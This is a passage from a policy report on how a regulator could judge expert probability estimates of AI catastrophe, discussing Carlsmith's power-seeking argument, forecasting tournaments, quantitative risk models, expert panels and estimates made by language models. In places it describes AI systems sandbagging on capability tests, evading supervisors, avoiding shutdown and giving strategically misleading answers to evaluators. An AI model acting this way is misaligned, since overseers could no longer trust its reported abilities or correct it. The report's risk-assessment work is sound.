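| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The groups' estimates barely converged, and some of the changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because they had come to think a slowdown in AI research was more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after concluding that the European Union and the United States would probably adopt some rules that reduced the risk.

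When the event was instead the death of more than 60% of people within any five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic gave a probability of 1% and the median concerned participant gave 32%. The ratio between the groups' medians fell from about 170 to 32, but the gap in percentage points widened. With a risk limit of 0.5%, the median sceptic's estimate would be below the limit for existential catastrophe but above it for mass death. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

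The groups came closest on a much broader question, which asked how likely it was that at least one of several bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being, would occur in the next thousand years. Their medians were 30% and 40%. The concerned group expected most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the period. The same 22 people can therefore appear to agree roughly or to differ more than a hundredfold, depending on the question.

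Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute traces the dispute to disagreements about how soon AI will be far more capable than people, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. A regulator can therefore ask each estimator about those points instead of arguing over the final percentage.

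### What the reasoning should contain

An estimator should set out the steps that lead from present AI to the catastrophe, with a probability for each if she used one. She should also separate claims about the world from choices of definition and value. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, similarly sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. An AI researcher may have special authority on the factual and causal premises. The regulator should settle most of the definitional and moral ones itself when it defines the event and sets its limit.

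Each step in the argument needs its own evidence, because evidence for one step may not support the next. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examines separately whether AI systems will know when they are in training, whether they will develop goals that conflict with people's, and whether they will seek power to achieve those goals. An experiment in which an AI system pursues the wrong goal does not show that it would seek power over people, let alone that it would succeed.

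The estimator should also state the strongest opposing argument in a form its supporters would accept, and answer it. A regulator could test this by asking a critic whether she recognises her position in the estimator's summary. This check is useful even when both sides have studied the dispute for weeks, as they had in the adversarial collaboration. The participants summarised each other's arguments well overall, but a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position omitted its first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

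Finally, she should say what would change her estimate, and by how much. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for "cruxes", events that might happen by 2030 and would shift their view of the risk. In one of their illustrations, a forecaster who puts catastrophe at 25% thinks a certain event is 20% likely. Her estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it does not. These answers are consistent with her original estimate, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%.

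Some events that seem important do not affect an estimate. In a worked example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a public repository of data and code, a forecaster gives a 3% chance of catastrophe and a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would be 3% whether or not the attack happened, so a regulator would learn nothing new by reviewing it after such an attack.

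Even a good crux may do little to reduce disagreement. One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. It is still worth asking experts what would change their estimates, but the regulator should not expect the answers to bring the estimates together soon.

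### Six premises multiplied

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most fully explained estimates of AI risk while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. Such systems might seek power because it would help them reach almost any goal. Carlsmith estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070, and loosely defines such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures.

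He gives a probability to each of six premises on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
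| 4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for and against most of these figures. He gives the second premise 80% because planning ahead seems useful for many tasks, and leaves 20% because collections of specialised systems might do those tasks instead. He gives the third only 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone uses a system. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from a total loss of human control.

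The sixth premise is largely a value judgement. Someone who thought a future run by AI systems might be good could accept the first five figures and give the sixth 30%, for a total of about 1.6%. That total would fall below a 5% limit without any disagreement about AI technology. A regulator can avoid this by defining its event as the permanent loss of human control, which makes the relevant figure 5.4%, the product of the first five.

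Carlsmith's report meets most of the conditions for good reasoning. It is weaker on the step from evidence to numbers, since the arguments for giving the third premise 40% would support 30% or 60% almost as well. Carlsmith concedes that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes that someone must later verify. He also mentions, as general reasons for doubt, that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong and that most of the people he discusses AI risk with were already worried about it.

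Joe Carlsmith's estimate in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" needs updating. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall figure had risen to more than 10%, but he left the report's six probabilities unchanged, so they explain only his earlier figure. Both figures also predate the release of ChatGPT. A regulator that wants to use the higher one should ask him which of the six probabilities he would change and why.

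Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the argument, including philosophers, AI safety researchers and an academic computer scientist. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Small differences at each step can compound, but not enough to explain this range. A reviewer who gave all six premises the same probability would need about 8% for each to reach the lowest estimate and about 96% to reach the highest. The reviewers had read the same argument and evidently disagreed about much of it. Because the argument is divided into separate premises, a regulator can find out which ones they disagreed about.

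### Whether long chains make a number too low

A common objection to this method is that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, because people hesitate to give very high probabilities. If someone never goes above 90% for any step, their estimate for an event with six steps cannot exceed 53%, and with twelve steps it cannot exceed 28%. If each step were really 99% likely, the correct answers would be 94% and 89%.

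Forecasters also struggle to imagine fully that the earlier steps have already happened. If two steps each seem 50% likely today, multiplying them gives 25%. But if the first would make the second 90% likely, the right answer is 45%. This error was probably one reason Nate Silver's 2% estimate of Trump's chance of winning the nomination was too low.

The third problem is that the catastrophe might happen even if some of the premises are false. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith acknowledges all three problems and calls estimates from his premises lower bounds. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking that does not fit the premises, but this addition still leaves out other routes, such as people using AI to seize power. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking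 AI*, a reader objected that treating the 5% as the total implied about 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which the reader thought was far too confident.

Carlsmith tried to check for the first two biases by rewriting his argument with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to his original result. As he admits, the check is not very strong, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better test would be for an independent expert to assign probabilities to the three premises without seeing the six.

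Some reviewers thought the problem was the direction of the argument. Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one can also list what must go right to avoid it. If safety requires five things, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of achieving all five is 33%, which leaves a 67% risk. When the argument is framed this way, the reluctance to give high probabilities raises the estimate of catastrophe instead of lowering it.

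Neither direction is neutral, and using fewer steps can hide how many things an outcome depends on. A regulator should therefore ask for the probability in both directions and at two levels of detail. If an estimator gets 5% one way and 40% another, she does not yet have an estimate, and the regulator should ask her to reconcile the figures and admit neither until she has.

### How a quantitative risk model produces an estimate

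A risk model replaces a single person's chain of reasoning with a documented calculation that several experts contribute to. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose one for the organisation SaferAI. They developed it for cyberattacks that criminals or governments carry out with the help of language models, and published the full cyber models separately.

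The modellers begin with a scenario that specifies who attacks, what they attack and how, such as a criminal group attacking a hospital with ransomware. Their example categories allow 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they choose a few based on past attacks, plausibility and how AI might help.

They then divide the scenario into parameters, the quantities that determine the risk. For an attack, these are the number of groups that might try it, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage if the attack succeeds. They first estimate each parameter for attackers who use little or no AI, based on incident reports and other historical data. To check their reviewers, they altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three.

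Next, the modellers choose capability indicators, which measure what an AI system can do. Most are benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Experts consider a task of known difficulty and estimate what would happen if attackers had an AI system that could do that task and all the easier ones, but usually failed at harder ones. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group with this system would be to write a certain kind of malicious program. The modellers repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty to estimate how each parameter changes as AI improves. When a company releases a new system, they use its benchmark results to choose the parameter values.

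Each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers as a group, with experienced forecasters questioning their reasons, and revise their estimates individually. Murray and colleagues report that one model can take specialists up to a month of part-time work, which is one reason the researchers also experiment with AI-simulated experts.

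In the last step, a computer combines the revised estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run it selects one expert, draws a value for every parameter from the ranges she considers plausible, and calculates the result. The results of many runs form a distribution that shows how uncertain the experts are. Taking all the values in a run from the same expert avoids combining one person's view of the attackers with another's incompatible view of the defences.

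### What an outsider needs to rerun it

An outsider can rerun a model only if its authors disclose more than the result and a description of the method. She needs:

- the exact event, period and policy assumptions, and the scenarios the modellers rejected as well as those they chose;
- the parameters, the formulas that connect them, and the assumptions about which ones vary together;
- the historical data, the benchmark tasks and scores, and the version of each AI system tested;
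- the questions as the experts saw them, with each expert's first and revised answers and reasons;
- the rule for combining the answers, and the computer code.

The experts' first answers show whether the discussion changed their minds or merely made them conform. The rejected scenarios also matter, because a company could otherwise lower the result by modelling only attacks that its system is bad at.

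The repository for the adversarial collaboration shows that this kind of disclosure is feasible. The Forecasting Research Institute published the code and the forecasts, so anyone can repeat the calculations. However, the forecasters appear under pseudonyms, so nobody can question a particular one. A regulator that followed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's condition about named experts would also want their names.

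An outsider who gets the same result from the same inputs has shown that the calculation is correct, but not that the inputs are right. To test the inputs, she could put the same questions to a new group of experts or replace a disputed value with her own.

### Finding the assumption that decides the result

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how much the result moves. It is especially useful to a regulator with a tolerance limit, because it can show which assumption puts an estimate above or below that limit.

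Imagine a model of an AI-assisted biological attack large enough to count as a catastrophe. Without AI, malicious groups make 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. These figures are invented and chosen for simplicity. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of attempts and *q* the chance that each succeeds. The modellers expect AI to double the attempts and triple the chance of success:

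| Effect of AI | Attempts per year | Chance each succeeds | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| More attempts only | 40 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Better attempts only | 20 | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| Both | 40 | 0.3% | 11.3% |

Of the two assumptions, only the one about success would by itself push the activity over an annual limit of 5%. At 20 attempts a year, the annual risk exceeds that limit once each attempt's chance of success passes about 0.26%. The regulator can therefore start by investigating whether AI raises that chance from 0.1% to more than 0.26%. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI could provide some evidence.

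The same analysis works for Carlsmith's premises. Lowering either the third or the fifth from 40% to 38% brings his total down to 4.9%, just under a 5% limit, and raising either to 78% brings it to 10%. No change to any other single premise could raise the total that far, since even certainty about the first or the fourth would bring it to only 7.9%. The regulator should therefore concentrate on the third and fifth premises, which concern how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain a serious failure.

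Changing one input at a time can understate the uncertainty, because several inputs may be wrong in the same direction. When Carlsmith set all his premises to low values and then to high values, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. If the regulator applied the worst-case rule and entered 40% as his estimate, disclosing the range would leave him worse off than an expert who gave only a single figure of 5%. The regulator should therefore ask every estimator for the same kind of range and decide in advance which figure from it will count.

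Some important assumptions are missing from the list of inputs. Murray and colleagues assume that tests measure an AI system's abilities accurately. But testers may fail to bring out everything a system can do, and a system may deliberately perform badly (sandbagging). Either would lower the result of every model that relied on those tests. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such underperformance would matter more than any other parameter if they modelled it explicitly. A regulator should ask modellers which assumptions they held fixed and which they varied.

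### Routes a model leaves out

A risk model estimates danger only from the routes to catastrophe it includes. Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term for causes they have not modelled. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity but acknowledge that they have not covered every path. They also warn that their method probably underestimates extreme losses, that their scenarios favour familiar kinds of attack, and that they have not estimated total risk. They believe the method would also work for biological weapons and loss of control, but so far have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

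A low result from a model that covers only some routes to catastrophe cannot show that total risk is below a limit. If the modelled routes have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and all the others together have an independent 4% chance, the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.96, or about 5.9%. That total exceeds a 5% limit even though the model's result is below it. A high result is more informative because other routes can only add to the risk. If the modelled routes alone came to 6%, the activity would exceed the limit regardless of the risk from other routes.

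The regulator could also divide its limit among the routes and compare each model's estimate with the share for the route it covers. Murray and colleagues suggest something similar for groups of scenarios. But someone would have to judge how much of the danger each scenario represents, and that judgement could affect the result as much as anything in the model. Requiring a separate estimate for everything the model leaves out would be simpler. That estimate will be less rigorous than the rest, but omitting it has the same effect as setting it to zero.

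### Clear arguments that may be wrong

An estimator can satisfy every condition and still be badly wrong. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups explained their reasoning at length and ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%, which cannot both be close to the truth. A regulator could not have determined which group to believe by checking their reasoning.

Debate rarely settles such disputes, even among academics who can run experiments. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations described some change of belief, 24% described none, and about 41% said it was complicated. Many gained a more precise idea of when each theory applied. A regulator can hope for the same benefit but should not treat continued disagreement as proof of careless reasoning.

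These conditions may also favour one kind of thinker. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that people who predict a break with history have to explain how it would happen, so they need longer arguments whether or not they prefer them. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that a case that is harder to make is also less likely to be true.

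A regulator that demanded a long chain of premises might reject a sound sceptical estimate because the argument for it had only one step. A regulator should accept an argument from history if the estimator says which past events she is using, why AI resembles them and what would count as a break with the pattern.

Checking the reasoning is still worthwhile because it excludes estimates that nobody can examine and lets critics dispute specific steps in the others. Because Carlsmith derives his 5% from separate premises, someone who disputes it can say that testing will catch dangerous systems and explain why the third premise should be 10%, rather than only offering another number.

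### Dangerous details and trade secrets

Full disclosure can cause harm. A detailed model of a biological attack shows where attackers most often fail and how much help they would need to get past that stage, which is useful to attackers as well as defenders. A model of an unreleased AI system may also reveal test results that its developer has good commercial reasons to keep from competitors. If the regulator required publication without exception, it would face the same objection as the EPA's 2021 rule on research data.

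Confidential review, like the review the Six Cities researchers arranged, can solve much of this problem. Independent specialists would receive the whole model, rerun it, change its main assumptions and report to the regulator. The public version could still state the event, the date, the policy assumptions, the broad routes to catastrophe, the range of results and the kind of assumption that decided the outcome. It would leave out laboratory methods, weaknesses in particular defences and details of unreleased products. Reviewers should also publish any disagreements they have, in general terms if necessary.

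A reviewer's assurance does not fully meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that the people affected by a restriction be able to examine the grounds for it. The regulator could also let the affected company, or a group that opposes the activity, appoint an expert to inspect the confidential parts under a duty of secrecy. Courts already use similar arrangements for trade secrets.

A company could also abuse secrecy by publishing the reassuring parts of its model and calling the rest dangerous. Reviewers should therefore decide what is too hazardous to publish, and the company should have to justify each claim of commercial secrecy. If the company will not show reviewers the entire model, the regulator should not admit the estimate, because nobody outside the company could check it.

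## Deciding who counts as a relevant expert

Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe requires knowledge of several unrelated subjects. The researcher who arrived at 12% combined her estimates for superhuman AI (60%), loss of control (40%) and extinction (50%). Estimating the chance of superhuman AI requires knowing how AI systems work and improve. Estimating the chance of losing control also requires knowing how companies and governments respond when a system misbehaves. The chance of extinction depends on how a specific harm would unfold, which may be a question for a virologist, a computer security specialist or a historian of war. All three estimates also require skill in turning evidence into a probability, which few of these careers teach.

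An AI researcher may therefore be an expert on only part of her estimate. If her first two figures are right but the chance of extinction after a loss of control is 5%, her overall estimate should be 1.2%.

### Too few people with both kinds of knowledge

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants said that experts in fields such as cyberattacks are scarce, and that those who also understand AI development are even scarcer, although a meaningful estimate needs both kinds of knowledge. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as more people learn how AI systems behave in practice. Some participants saw skilled general forecasters as a partial substitute. Others doubted that a generalist could judge, for example, how much a given AI ability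 would help an attacker at one step of a cyberattack.

A regulator can also divide the question among specialists, but they must all have the same situation in mind. Suppose an AI researcher estimates a 30% chance that someone will build a system that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A virologist puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if such a system exists, but she is imagining one that merely summarises textbooks. Multiplying the two gives 3%, which represents neither person's view because they were judging different systems. The regulator should write down what the system can do and ask both experts to base their estimates on that description.

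### The MIT Delphi study

Most surveys deal with the shortage by setting a modest entry requirement and recruiting widely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts in 37 countries. Participants qualified with at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI research lab, safety organisation or government AI agency, or a university post focused on AI risk. They could instead qualify with three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Policy documents and widely used drafts counted, as did peer-reviewed papers.

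Only three of the 272 panel members qualified through publications without also meeting the experience condition. If the organisers had required both, they would have lost 44 people, or 16% of the panel.

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The first round, in September 2025, covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Participants could revise their ratings in October and again in November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

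For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause in the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale that is hard to quantify, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts did this once assuming no additional safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

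Without new safeguards, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic safeguards it stayed above 10% for five of them and above 5% for all 24. These are four of the most severe risks:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
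| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But the study's definition of catastrophe is so broad that a harm could meet it without killing anyone. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. They note that forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as about 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

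The 18 results also can't be added to get one overall probability. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they always occurred together, that chance would be 10%. The organisers did not ask for this combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This is better than having everyone rate everything, but the categories were broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks", with 84 self-declared experts, included biological and nuclear weapons as well as malicious software, so a malware specialist with no training in biology could rate the whole category.

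### Who qualifies under other rules

AI Impacts selects experts by whether they have published technical AI research. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published at one of six leading AI venues. This rule is easy to check and leaves the organisers little room to favour people they agree with. But Grace and colleagues asked these researchers about human extinction, and publishing a paper on image recognition does not qualify someone to predict that.

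Applying both rules to the same hypothetical people shows how different they are:

| Person | MIT Delphi study | AI Impacts survey |
|---|---|---|
| University machine-learning researcher who publishes at a leading venue but has never worked on risk | No | Yes |
| Analyst with three years at an AI governance organisation and no technical papers | Yes | No |
| Safety researcher at an AI lab who publishes at a leading venue | Yes | Yes |
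| Virologist who has never worked on AI | No | No |
| Superforecaster who has never worked on AI | No | No |

Carlsmith, a philosopher, would qualify for the AI Impacts survey only if he had published at one of its six venues. A regulator that adopted this rule could exclude his estimate while admitting one from a researcher who had never thought about AI catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute recruits experts for its LEAP panel from several fields, including computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. It also surveys superforecasters and the public and reports each group's answers separately, so a reader can see how much the choice of group matters. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, the groups predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date was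 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

A panel's membership can affect what a question means. Some LEAP questions asked members to predict what share of the panel would later choose a given description of AI progress, so the answer depends partly on whom the institute invites. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute's report at first presented the answers as ordinary probabilities, and it corrected the wording after readers objected. A regulator should ask about events in the world rather than how the panel will later describe them.

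### How an entry rule shapes the answer

An entry rule can favour one side before anyone answers a question. The Delphi study's experience condition probably excludes many sceptics, because people who dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe seldom spend two years working to prevent it. A publication rule has a milder version of this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. That optimism could lead them to expect powerful AI sooner without making them more worried about it.

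Recruitment can strengthen the effect. The Delphi organisers invited people from a database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, contacted professional networks and posted a self-nomination form online. They could track responses only for the first two routes, where 163 of 826 invited experts (20%) completed the survey. They acknowledge that volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

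Non-response can distort a survey even if its entry rule is neutral. Let *r* be the share of invited people who reply, *s* the share of those repliers who give at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and *u* the unknown share of non-respondents who would do the same. The share among everyone invited is then:

*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and their median answer on extinction was 5% for most versions of the question. If exactly half of them gave at least 5%, the share of all invited researchers who would do so could be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on how those who didn't take part would have answered.

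AI Impacts gives good reasons to think the true figure is not near either extreme. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey. An informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions. If all of those people would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the participants, the median for everyone invited would be at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which was also 5%.

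Comparing the backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents is less informative, because people with similar careers can hold different opinions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country between 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work at universities. The organisers saw no worrying bias overall, but such a survey could still under-represent company staff who know the newest systems.

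Asking non-respondents for their views would be better, but it is difficult. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports an older survey, describes an attempt to press 28 of them by email, of whom three answered. One invited speaker had refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire". Surveys that depend on replies tend to miss people like him.

Leaving out whole disciplines causes a different kind of error, one whose direction is hard to predict. A virologist might know that an engineered outbreak would probably die out, or that laboratories are less secure than AI researchers assume. A regulator cannot correct for her absence by adjusting the other estimates up or down, so it needs to ask her.

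### Whether insiders overestimate the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that self-selection pushes estimates up applies especially to AI safety researchers. These researchers also read detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong and spend their time with colleagues who agree, which can make those scenarios seem more likely. The Delphi organisers concede that their experts have no proven forecasting record, and that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They describe their results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but 2% and 20% are an order of magnitude apart.

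But people may also enter a field because they examined the evidence and were right to worry. The Department of Energy needed volcanologists at Yucca Mountain, even though most of them presumably consider volcanoes important. Insiders may know about test results and failed safeguards that outsiders learn of much later, if at all. Outsiders who rely on what they know of last year's systems could underestimate the current ones.

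AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median for extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This weakens the claim that concern about AI drives the high estimates, because it suggests that a small group of worried researchers did not create the median.

The respondents who best counter the objection that the experts are self-selected are also the ones a regulator has the least reason to treat as experts on catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Their agreement with better-informed colleagues could mean that the conclusion is easy to reach, or that both groups picked 5% as a conveniently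 small number.

A regulator should ask what an insider knows that others do not, rather than apply a fixed correction such as halving every estimate from a safety researcher. Neither side of this debate justifies such a correction. If an insider has seen a system evade its supervisors, other specialists can examine that evidence, but without such evidence her job gives her estimate no special authority.

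### Estimates from AI systems

AI systems might seem to offer a way around the shortage, since they were trained on text from every relevant discipline and are cheap to question. Julian Kauk questioned 241 models for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, and their estimates varied much less than those of human researchers. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

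The models' agreement is weak evidence because they probably learned from many of the same texts. They referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. If a regulator added the models, with their mean of 10.2%, to the nine experts at 1% and one at 20%, the average would rise from 2.9% to 9.9%. A limit of 5% would then block the activity largely because of estimates that may repeat published polls.

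The models' estimates also rose with price, from a typical 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so their estimates may be better informed, but the difference may also come from how developers trained them. Answers varied between runs of the same model too. Kauk averaged five runs of each, which raised a standard measure of reliability from 0.54 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect consistency, but this does not show that the estimates are accurate.

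A more careful approach is to simulate a panel of experts, with each AI system playing a specialist and estimating one part of a risk model. Murray and colleagues tried this in 2025. Jackson and colleagues review this and related work and find some promise. In some studies, simulated experts' estimates correlated strongly with those of human experts or with known answers. Telling a model to act as an expert in a given field improved its output.

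The same review describes serious gaps in this evidence. AutoElicit generates initial probability estimates that experts can refine in ordinary language, but its creators tested it on tasks such as classifying patients, which are much better defined than AI catastrophe. Another study found that models were biased towards situations well represented in their training data and that different models gave inconsistent answers. Researchers studying cyber risks obtained coherent estimates that moved in plausible directions, but they have not shown that the estimates are accurate.

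When a regulator applies a limit, it matters more that estimates are close to the true risks than that they correlate with them. Suppose the true risks of three activities are 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and a model estimates 5.5%, 11% and 22%. The correlation is perfect, but every estimate is eleven times too high, so all three activities would be rejected under a 5% limit that they actually meet. Someone would need to know the true risks to discover the error.

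Nobody knows the correct probability of AI catastrophe. Researchers can compare simulated experts with human ones, but the humans disagree widely, so a model's estimates could match one group's and differ from another's. Forecasting benchmarks such as ForecastBench compare AI systems with people on questions whose answers can be checked. According to Jackson and colleagues, these benchmarks do not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. A good score would show general forecasting skill but could not confirm a probability of extinction.

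Using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may recognise when they are being evaluated and give strategically misleading answers. A company could also train a model, even unintentionally, to give reassuring estimates. At a minimum, a regulator should not rely on an estimate from the system it is assessing or from another system by the same developer.

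For now, a regulator should not admit an AI system's estimate as an expert opinion. It could use AI systems to find scenarios that a panel has missed, check that the probabilities are consistent or suggest starting values. A named person would have to adopt any resulting number, explain it in her own words and answer questions about it. The regulator could reconsider if models build a strong record on relevant technical questions and give stable answers when the questions are reworded. Kauk suggests testing whether the models' estimates of catastrophe stay the same when developers remove published estimates from the training data. If they did, the objection that the models merely repeat polls would be much weaker.

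### Requirements for members and for the panel

No single credential covers every subject relevant to AI catastrophe, so a regulator should not require a particular one. Each expert should demonstrate knowledge of at least one of these subjects through research, practical experience or a documented forecasting record. Experts should also state which of their probabilities rest on that knowledge and which they have taken from others. The regulator can then give them practice in estimating probabilities, which is easier to teach in a few days than a subject such as virology.

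The panel as a whole should cover AI systems, the specific routes to catastrophe, the response of institutions and probabilistic reasoning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's diversity condition also applies to the whole group. Judging the group this way lets a virologist or a scholar of international conflict join without two years of work on AI risk, so it also lets in people who have never found the case for AI catastrophe convincing. Separate places for each kind of knowledge would stop the largest or most enthusiastic field from filling the panel.

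The regulator should draw candidates from lists that it defines in advance, such as authors in a field or staff of particular institutions. It can accept nominations to find people the lists miss, but it should report how each member joined. It should also publish how many people it invited from each field, how many declined and any reasons they gave. A short follow-up with randomly chosen non-respondents would be worth funding, because the regulator could learn more about bias from a few dozen of their answers than from thousands of extra volunteers.

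The regulator should also test how much the result depends on the panel's composition. If six AI safety researchers estimate 15%, three virologists 2% and three political scientists 3%, the average is 8.75%, but without the safety researchers it is 2.5%. Under a 5% limit, the decision depends on whether the safety researchers are included, and the regulator would have to explain why they deserve half the seats. If it uses the worst-case rule, it should fix the panel's size before inviting anyone, so that nobody can add members later to push up the highest estimate.

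## Testing an estimator's track record

The members of a panel can together cover every relevant subject and still be bad at estimating probabilities. The usual check is to compare an expert's earlier forecasts with what happened. Nobody can do this for forecasts of AI catastrophe, so a regulator has to decide how much it can learn from an expert's record on other questions.

### Two ways to score a forecast

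The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is −ln(*p*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. In this form, lower is better for both the Brier and logarithmic scores, and a perfect forecast gets zero. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every Brier score but does not change anyone's rank.

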